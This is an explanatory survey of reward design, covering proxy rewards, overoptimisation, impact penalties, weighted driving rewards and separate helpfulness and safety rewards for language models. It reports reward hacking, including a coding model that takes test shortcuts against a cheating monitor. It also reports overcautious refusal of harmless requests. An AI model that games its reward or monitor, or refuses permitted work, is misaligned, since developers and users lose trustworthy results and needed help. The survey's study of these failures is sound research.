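# Robust reward design: combining reward terms with penalties for impact, uncertainty and distribution shift

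## Reward functions, proxies and penalty terms

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action, to increase the total reward. A robot's actions are motor movements, while a language model's are pieces of text. The language model is itself the policy, which gives a probability to every possible next piece.

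A video game comes with a score that can serve as the reward, but most useful work does not. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that for tasks like answering email or running a business, the objective is available only indirectly, through the user's intentions. The true reward is what the designers want. Usually nobody can write it down or measure it in full, so designers build a proxy reward, which is a score that a computer can calculate, and train the system to maximise that.

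Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, or that lower it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. A designer might reward the robot for using bleach because it ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more. A policy trained on that reward can score very well by pouring bleach down the drain. The correlation between bleach use and cleaning held only for ordinary behaviour, and training moved the policy away from it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

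Pan and colleagues (2022) sorted proxy errors into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Roughly, a misweighting error puts the wrong weights on the right quantities, an ontological error uses the wrong quantity for the right concept (bleach for cleanliness), and a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. Adding a term to the reward can supply a missing quantity, but it also adds another weight that could be wrong.

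### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Designers can train a proxy instead of writing it by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough to train it on Atari games and simulated robot locomotion.

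*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the version for text. People compare pairs of summaries of the same post. A neural network, the reward model, learns to give each summary a score such that the difference between two scores predicts which one people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A leads by one point, the reward model predicts that A will be preferred about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write summaries that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

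A reward model reduces everything people care about in a response to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that problems start with this compression. An authoritative tone or tidy formatting may have won approval so consistently in the comparisons used to train the model that the score rises with them, whether or not the answer is good. They also note that hard optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

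A policy can exploit a reward model even without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of increasing n for a toy model with five possible outputs. The average true reward is 0.3085 before selection. As n grows, it rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10, because the system increasingly selects an output that the proxy overrates. That output has a probability of 0.005 in the original model, so ten samples include it about 5% of the time, a hundred samples 39% of the time, and a thousand samples almost always. A small n is safe here only because the samples rarely include that output.

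### The gold-reward-model test

The true reward is known in the toy model but not for real language models, and collecting enough human judgements to track it through training is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoids this expense by using a large reward model's scores in place of human judgements. Several later experiments on penalties use the same method.

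In this setup, the experimenters take one large reward model, the gold reward model, and define its score as the true reward. The gold model labels pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and the experimenters train smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. They then optimise a policy using only a proxy's score, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and score its responses with both models along the way. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters, 100,000 labelled pairs (a tenth of them held back for checking) and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

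The proxy score keeps rising. The gold score rises at first, peaks and then falls, and the stage where the two part company is overoptimisation. To put a scale on it, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, in units called nats. For best-of-n this needs no experiment, since the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n: about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000. With D for the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n fitted the curve

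gold score = D(α − βD)

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The score peaks at D = α/2β. At twice that distance, which is four times the divergence, the whole gain has gone and the responses are no better than those of the starting model. Gao and colleagues chose this curve on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it counts as a real prediction. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, D(α − β log D), with its own constants.

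Proxies improve with more comparisons, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the test at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Taken at face value, the formula implies that going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%. It also implies that the divergence allowed should grow no faster than log M, because letting the policy drift further risks overoptimisation.

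The pattern also occurs with rewards that aren't learned models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a baseline run in which a language model was trained on medical questions with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, as its reward. The gold score, on questions unlike the training ones, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, while the proxy score used as the training reward rose throughout, reaching 72%.

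The test treats the gold model as right by definition, so it cannot reveal a policy that fools people. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that a model's judgements are more consistent than those of humans, and calls for checks in real settings. Experimenters usually compare the average proxy score with the average gold score, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that averages miss disagreements among the highest-scoring responses, which matter most when optimising a policy. The test gives good evidence about whether one defence delays overoptimisation longer than another, but weaker evidence about how a defence will perform with human judges.

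### Adding terms to the reward

One response to a proxy that fails under pressure is to change the sum that the policy maximises. In general form:

R = r_primary + a·r_safety + b·r_auxiliary − c·impact − d·uncertainty − e·shift

- r_primary scores the main task.
- r_safety scores the avoidance of harm separately, so that harm has a number of its own and doesn't vanish into the task score.
- r_auxiliary scores side goals, such as keeping to a required output format.
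- The impact term subtracts reward for changing the world more than some chosen baseline would.
- The uncertainty term subtracts reward where the proxy is likely to be wrong, for instance where several reward models trained for the same task (an ensemble) disagree.
- The shift term subtracts reward for behaviour unlike the reference policy or unlike the training data.

The weights a to e set how much each term counts relative to the others. The formula is a composite, and a designer can set any weight to zero.

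"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) uses the example of a cleaning robot whose reward for moving a box doesn't account for a vase in the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but nobody can list every object that a robot might damage. This is the motivation for an impact penalty, which penalises change in general.

The hard part of designing an impact penalty is defining change. If the penalty is the distance between the present state of the world and the starting state, the robot has a reason to resist all change, including changes that people make. A better penalty compares the world with what it would have been had the robot stayed passive. But passivity is also hard to define, since a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box can cause harm. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested using a known safe policy as the baseline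 instead. Even then, the result depends on how the designer describes the world. For example, a spinning fan can be described as a constant part of the room or as something that changes all the time.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing a robot's influence, meaning what it *could* do. The measure it discusses is empowerment, the maximum amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about the future state of its surroundings. Empowerment measures how precise the agent's control is, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as one bit, because the agent can only press it or not. Penalizing empowerment can also reward the robot for destroying a vase, since doing so removes the option of breaking it later.

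As one defence against reward hacking itself, Amodei and colleagues proposed combining several proxies for the same informal goal by taking their average, their minimum or a quantile. Suppose three proxies give a response 0.2, 0.2 and 5. The average is 1.8, so one inflated score raises the combined reward, whereas the minimum stays at 0.2. Under the minimum, a policy must inflate all the scores at once to benefit. Amodei and colleagues warned that some bad behaviours may do this, because they affect all the scores in a correlated way. They called these approaches preliminary and suggested experiments for others to run.

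### Why a penalty is also a proxy

The vase is a small example of a problem that affects every term in the formula. The policy maximises the whole sum, so it gains as much from lowering the *measured* impact as from raising the task score by the same weighted amount, even if the real impact does not fall. A penalty is therefore also a proxy, for harm or for error, and training can exploit it like any other. Even if the penalty is accurate, the policy will still take a penalised action whenever that action raises the other terms by more than the penalty subtracts.

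*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises the question of whether a proxy is safe to maximise. It calls a proxy and the true reward function hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the two functions are unhackable, and moving to a policy in the set with a higher proxy score can never decrease the true reward.

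In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two rooms.

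Such harmless omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random, with any probabilities), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant. A constant reward is useless for training, and a proxy that matches the true reward's ranking already ranks every policy correctly. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both.

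The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often, on average, it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The rewards are the weights. When two such sums rank policies differently, there is a direction in which changing the counts raises one sum and lowers the other. If a set of policies includes all the small variations on some policy, one of those variations changes the counts in that direction. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets contain small variations too.

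For a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is non-constant and differs from the true reward, as long as the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this condition as a correction. However, the proof constructs the proxy from the true reward, which a designer doesn't have.

If every term in the general formula depends only on the current state and action, the sum is itself a reward function, and the theorem applies to it as it did to the proxy without the extra terms. A penalty on drift from the reference policy falls outside the theorem because it depends on the policy's own probabilities. It keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing hacking in practice requires restricting the available policies or controlling the optimisation, unless one gives up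 on optimising rewards.

Their definition is strict, as they acknowledge. A single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable even if training would never find it, so a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition too restrictive to be useful and start from how designers actually choose proxies. In their definition, a proxy need only correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy achieved. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. This standard seems more practical for judging a penalty, since it depends on whether the trained system is worse than the one its designers started with. The theorem still matters because it shows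 that designers cannot count on extra terms to make the sum safe to maximise without limit.

### Four questions for any term

A penalty term's name is a poor guide to what it measures. "Impact" may mean the distance from the starting state or the difference from a passive baseline, and a policy responds only to the quantity the program computes.

The experiments in *HACKTRACE* (2026) show that a penalty's effect depends heavily on its weight. A language model learned to write code for a reward of 1 if the visible tests passed and 0 otherwise, minus a weight times a monitor's suspicion of cheating, from 0 to 1. At a weight of 0.5, a shortcut that the monitor catches with full confidence still earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is more than an honest failure, which earns at most 0. Weights of 2 and 10 brought shortcuts down to 1–5%, whereas a weight of 1 left them at 30–39%. The weight can also be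 adjusted automatically. *IR³* (2026) describes both a fixed penalty strength and a multiplier that rises when measured hacking exceeds a ceiling and falls when hacking is below it. Somebody still has to choose the ceiling, and Laidlaw and colleagues make the general point that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights.

A penalty term can reduce performance. If the weight on impact is large enough, the best policy is to do whatever the baseline does, which may be nothing. Leike and colleagues list economy among the properties they want from any alignment method, because developers have a reason to build unsafe systems if safe ones cost more or perform worse.

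A term can prevent one bad behaviour and leave another unpenalised. Amodei and colleagues, for example, considered capping the maximum reward. A cap would stop strategies that bet on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, but it would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing the dirt.

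## Weighted sums in rewards for self-driving cars

Driving has no built-in score, so researchers who train cars by reinforcement learning usually write the reward as a weighted sum. The car earns points for progress and loses points for collisions, jerky steering or leaving its lane, and the researchers choose by hand how much each counts. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023; preprint 2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 publications. Their sample included every paper on the subject that they had found at a top robotics or machine-learning venue, plus some from respected venues for autonomous driving. They studied ten in detail, a choice they describe as arbitrary, and wrote to the papers' authors for missing details.

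### Eight checks on a reward

Most of the checks need only the reward formula, so a designer can run them before training anything.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward encourage a style of driving instead of measuring outcomes? | Yes for 13 of 19, arguably for 2 more |
| Does a crash score higher than staying parked? | Yes for 7 of 9 |
| Does driving beat parking even at crash rates that people would not accept? | Yes for 9 of 9 |
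| Do trained cars exploit a loophole? | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Does the reward omit an outcome that matters? | Yes for 10 of 10 |
| Do two terms count the same outcome? | No count |
| Did the designers tune the reward by trial and error? | Yes for all 8 whose authors described the process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem description? | Yes for 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues treat failures on the first five checks as faults and on the last three as warnings. They acknowledge that some of the judgements are subjective. For example, they looked for omissions by assuming that a complete reward would cover eight things: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience and effects on the outside world.

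Rewarding a style of driving is called reward shaping. It gives the car more frequent feedback, which speeds up learning, but it can also change which policy scores best. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Jaritz and colleagues trained a car in a racing game and rewarded it for staying near the centre of the track. They reported that it stayed there even when a different line would have been faster. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards among the ten came with such a guarantee.

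The survey compares staying parked with a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway. It does this for nine rewards because collisions could not happen in the tenth task. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1. A total wreck therefore cancels out 0.02 millimetres of progress. By the survey's calculation, half of a one-kilometre trip followed by a crash earns 501 points, while staying parked earns none.

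### The indifference test

Only two of the nine rewards scored the parked car above the drive that was certain to end in a crash. A real trip carries only a risk of crashing, so it is more useful to find the crash probability at which driving and parking score the same.

As an invented example, a reward might give a car +1 per kilometre and −100 per crash. A parked car scores 0. A car that crashes once every 50 km gains 50 points and loses 100 for each crash, so it scores worse than a parked car. At one crash every 200 km, it gains 200 points for every 100 it loses, and driving scores better. The break-even point is one crash every 100 km, so any car that crashes less often than that outscores a parked one, even if people would consider it dangerous.

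Knox and colleagues calculate the tie from the scores of three trips:

score for parking = p × score for a successful trip + (1 − p) × score for a crash

Here p is the share of trips that must succeed for driving to match parking. One of the two cases is a reward by Isele and colleagues for crossing a junction, which gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing takes about 4 seconds and scores 0.8. Waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1, and crashing halfway scores −10.1. Solving for p gives 0.835, so driving and parking have the same expected reward when about one attempt in six ends in a crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so roughly five successful crossings and one half-crossing per crash come to 0.11 km per crash.

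In the other case, a reward by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds, a car that crashes once every 1.02 km scores the same as a parked one. (The appendix lists a crash score of −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and only the formula's value yields 1.02 km.) Under the remaining seven rewards, driving scores higher than parking even if every trip ends in a crash halfway.

The survey took its human crash rates from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which counts police-reported crashes per mile in the United States in 2014–2015. Drivers aged 16–17 had the highest rate. Knox and colleagues multiplied that rate by 37 to estimate the risk for a drunk driver of the same age. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as this drunk teenager and still earn as much reward as a parked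 car. The ratio implies on the order of 2,000 km per crash for the drunk teenager and tens of thousands of km for a sober one.

The comparison is rough, because police reports miss minor collisions and a junction is more dangerous per metre than an average road. Neither seems likely to account for a factor of 2,000. The test measures how much progress offsets a collision in the reward, which determines how much risk is worth taking to arrive sooner. It doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, since avoiding a collision usually still raises the score.

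A much larger collision penalty is an obvious fix, but a car that still drives badly may then learn that the best policy is to stay still. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that cars trained with rewards made only of penalties converged to speeds near zero, and describes overly cautious driving under another reward with large safety penalties. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

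### Choosing the weights by hand

All eight groups that described their process had written a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at the result and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This can overfit the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training. A reward that produced decent driving after a short training run may produce different behavior after a longer one.

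Newer papers still set weights by judgement. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) gives safe distance a weight of 0.8, and progress and an auxiliary term 0.2 each, "according to the task priorities". The longer of two rewards in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) has coefficients ranging from 3.0 for collisions down to 0.000025 for each time step. Such weights are hard to check by eye without knowing the units and typical size of the terms they multiply.

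The evidence on how much the exact weights matter is mixed. *Driving is a Game* (2025) found that changing them had only a minor effect on a driving benchmark, while removing whole terms clearly hurt performance. But *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) found that the effect depends on the term. In a traffic simulation, penalising acceleration too little did not lower the true reward, but penalising lane changes too little did, and the drop came abruptly as the models grew larger.

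Knox and colleagues propose expressing every reward term in money, so that designers can add the terms together without tuning separate weights. The penalty for a crash could then be based on a figure from outside the experiment, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020. Somebody would still have to choose a monetary value for outcomes such as frightening a passenger.

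It also leaves the problem of what each term measures. If the progress term is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

### Why a longer sum does not repair an omission

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies by letting simulated cars learn in traffic with one another. They traced part of the policies' shortfall on benchmarks to reward hacking at traffic lights and to a missing incentive to stop at stop signs. A designer can add a term for stop signs, but the reward may still omit other behavior that matters.

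Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such omissions become harmful. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's reward includes only J of these features, where J < L. All the features draw on a shared, limited resource, so once it runs out, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its reward as far as possible.

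If the robot reaches a final state, every unlisted feature is at its minimum. If one were not, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource for a listed feature and raise its reward.

The main theorem adds a condition because a feature at its lowest value may still be tolerable. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse for the person. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns on every feature are enough to meet this condition. When it holds, optimising *any* incomplete reward eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, as long as an unlisted feature can fall far enough. When it fails, this guarantee of harm does not apply to at least one incomplete reward.

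Their example is a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four features its designers care about: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement are at 1 and the other two are at 7, for a total of 16. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. If the system raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, it first reaches 5 on all four features, for a total of 20, the best possible. But the reward can still rise, so the system continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which lowers the total to 14.1, less than at the start.

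Adding diversity to the reward would help here, since the final total would be about 17.3, but well-being would still end at zero. The theorem applies whenever the reward omits at least one feature, so an extra term protects only its own feature. The harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall. In driving, stopping and making progress compete for time. A second spent waiting at a stop sign is a second without progress, so a stop is easy to give up if the reward doesn't include it.

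Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. One is to make the robot leave every unlisted feature unchanged. If the reward also values the listed features correctly, any gain in reward is then a gain in utility. It is hard to hold constant a large set of features that nobody has listed, and impact penalties are an attempt to do this.

The other approach is to let the person replace the reward at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot may wreck an unlisted feature for a negligible gain, because the person's only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. The approach therefore relies on the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an unlisted feature only to improve a listed one. The person should list the features that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource. In the recommendation example, those are initially revenue and engagement,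 and the person should stop the system when all four features reach 5. Utility improves throughout, provided the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates and doesn't interfere with them.

Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state in the model, but this requires both sets of assumptions, and the person must know at each update which features matter most.

Updating a reward interactively resembles the trial and error that Knox and colleagues criticise, but they accept one form of it. A designer who sees a car run a stop sign and realises that the reward never measured obedience to the law should change the reward. Knox and colleagues object to changing what counts as good driving to make a particular algorithm learn better.

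### Driving rewards since 2025

Recent work has changed the form of driving rewards, but they can still score a trip with a collision above staying parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated drivers +1 for reaching their goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets them continue after a crash. A driver that hits one car and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, while one that stays parked scores 0.

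*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these final scores count and a parked car scores 0, driving has the same average score as staying parked when about 71% of trips end in a collision with a vehicle, or 62.5% in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Safe reinforcement learning often limits risk by means other than the reward, so these figures don't describe how the trained car behaves.

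Extra reward terms can make driving safer. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), adding risk terms reduced the collision rate in moderate simulated traffic from 42.5% to 35.5%, and the complete reward achieved the highest success rates. A term can also discourage behavior that works only in simulation. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts 2 points when the steering jumps from one extreme to the other in a single step, which the simulator allows but a real car cannot do. Without this penalty, cars trained in the simulator slalom when they run on real hardware. The same reward has no explicit penalty for collisions, but a crash ends the run, so the car loses any reward it would have earned afterwards.

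*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives simulated cars different reward weights during training, so that one policy learns many driving styles, and then fixes the weights when the policy is in use. Someone still has to choose those weights, but can do so after training and revise them more easily.

A larger change is to multiply terms instead of adding them. *CaRL* (2025) criticises complex sums for the trade-offs they create and rewards only the share of the route completed. Infractions either end the episode or multiply the reward down. The resulting policy scored 91 on a standard planning benchmark, more than any earlier learned planner. Multiplication stops a car from earning comfort or lane-keeping points without making progress. But unless ending the episode carries its own penalty, a car that crashes halfway along its route still earns more than one that stays parked.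 The reward also gives no credit for arriving sooner.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in chunks of 3.2 seconds, multiplying progress by factors for speed, comfort and distance from danger, among others. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole chunk scores −5 regardless of progress, so a crash always scores below standing still. However, the −5 penalty is still hand-picked. If progress counts for at most 1 per step, a perfect chunk scores about 27.5, more than enough to offset five crashes.

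## Separate helpfulness and safety rewards for language models

For chat assistants, as for driving, doing the task well can conflict with avoiding harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organised answer is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is safer. If annotators give only one overall preference, each has to decide how much weight to give safety. Annotators in the study agreed 62% of the time when they gave a single ranking, but when they ranked the two qualities separately, they agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

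Separate rankings for helpfulness and safety let developers train a reward model for each, but the policy must still be trained to maximise a single quantity. Developers have combined the two scores by adding them, multiplying them, or maximising one while limiting the other.

### Adding the scores

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a sum that they developed at OpenAI. They started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added a safety score made of many small terms:

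total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

Most of the φ terms are probabilities that a simple statement about the response is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A second language model, the grader, estimates these probabilities. The remaining terms combine them into classes such as "ideal response". The request determines which statements count in a response's favour. For instance, a refusal is correct when a user asks for malware but wrong when a user asks for a summary of a news article about crime.

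Mu and colleagues fitted their weights to examples, whereas the driving researchers chose theirs by hand. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of known quality. If the prompt called for a refusal, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, a better response's total reward exceeded a worse one's by at least one point. For example, if the helpfulness model gives 3 to a dangerous answer and 1 to a refusal, the safety terms must favour the refusal by at least 3 points. The weights are therefore specific to one helpfulness model, and the examples test them only on the kinds of bad response the designers thought of.

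Members of the research team compared three models without knowing which was which:

| Training | Responses free of forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided most of the unnecessary refusals but was somewhat less safe. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the grader found forbidden content in about 4% of its responses, compared with 0.2% for the model trained with human comparisons. Mu and colleagues summarise the human ratings with an F1 score, an average of the table's two columns that gives more weight to the lower one. The rule-trained model scored 97.1 and the other 91.7. This score treats a percentage point of safety the same as a percentage point of answered requests,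 which may not suit a developer who worries more about dangerous answers. The rule-trained model's scores on four standard tests of general ability stayed close to those of the helpfulness-only model.

Mu and colleagues also tried hand-set weights on a smaller model. Multiplying those weights by ten raised the share of safe responses from 96.2% to 98.6% and lowered the share of harmless requests answered from 90.3% to 87.7%. With the fitted weights, 94.5% of responses were safe and the model answered 93.7% of harmless requests. (The appendix table appears to swap its headings for these two measures, so the figures here follow the main text.)

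### A weight that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues set a limit on harm instead of a fixed penalty for it. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Annotators also labelled each response as safe or harmful, considering 14 categories of harm. These labels set the cost model's zero point, so harmful responses should have a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

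Training should then maximise the average reward J_R while keeping J_C at or below zero, where J_C is the average cost plus a constant d that sets how strict the limit is. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns this constrained problem into a single expression:

minimise over policies, and maximise over λ ≥ 0: −J_R + λ·J_C

The multiplier λ is the weight on cost. When the policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive, so increasing λ increases the expression. When the policy is within the limit, J_C is negative and λ should fall. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ by the rule

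ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α·λ·J_C

where α is a small step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

The first round of training started with λ = 1 and α = 0.01. Suppose, hypothetically, that the policy stays 2 points over the limit. The first update adds 0.02 to the logarithm of λ, which raises λ to 1.02. λ reaches about 1.25 after 10 updates and about 2 after 25, so a point of cost then counts twice as much as a point of reward. The growth accelerates because each change in the logarithm is proportional to λ. If the policy then moves 2 points below the limit, the next update reduces λ from 2 to about 1.92, which increases the relative weight of helpfulness.

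Dai and colleagues applied the method for three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also rated the final model more helpful than the original, by a margin that corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because each round also added new human comparisons, and from the second round the researchers added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

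A comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained policies on reward minus ν times cost, with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better overall but still fell short of the self-adjusting version, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is reasonable evidence that the adjustment helped one 7-billion-parameter model in 2023, but we can infer little from it about how much the adjustment would help a current model.

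Dai and colleagues limited the average cost to 0 in the first round and −3 in the later two. They would have preferred to limit the cost of every response, but found that hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. With a limit of 0, nine responses with costs of −1 offset one with a cost of 9, so a policy can meet the limit while occasionally giving a very harmful answer.

Later methods change this part of the design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update rule for λ to models that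 handle images as well as text.

### Capping each score

A multiplier can also limit how far training raises a *desirable* score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used one to stop overoptimisation when the reward has several components. They define a component's proxy point as the score at which its overoptimisation begins.

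Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward component, METEOR, measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used an average of other automatic measures of text quality and variety as a substitute for the true reward. When they trained the model on either component alone, this average rose and then fell.

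The two components are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore plotted the true reward against both scores and fitted a surface to the points. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the proxy points they had found for each score separately, so capping each score at its own proxy point would aim for the wrong combination. We can't tell from this experiment how large the shift is in general, because it covers one pair of components and doesn't vary the correlation between them. The peak is also a prediction from the fitted surface, and none of the training runs reached it.

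To apply the caps, Moskovitz and colleagues gave each component its own multiplier, or weight. One version keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each score to equal its target. A component's weight rises when its score is below the target and falls when the score is above it. The weight can become negative, in which case training pushes the score back down. A second version only requires each score to reach its target. The weight cannot fall below zero, so the score may rise past the target as a side effect of training on the other component. A third version maximises the weighted sum of the scores but forbids any score from exceeding its cap.

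Moskovitz and colleagues report that keeping each component within its useful range improved the final evaluation. Finding that range is difficult because it requires some access to the true reward. One of their methods fits the surface to several complete training runs, while another uses less compute by searching for the targets during a single run and periodically checking the true reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapted the approach to a single learned reward model and also needed a gold reward model to locate the cap. Capping a safety score in the same way might keep the policy from learning to refuse everything, but Moskovitz and colleagues did not test their approach on safety.

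### Multiplying the scores

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a different design, which was used in training GPT-5. It was meant to replace training that taught a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. They show that an older model, o3, fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused a version that asked for the same information and sounded more suspicious.

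The new reward judges the response instead:

reward = h × s

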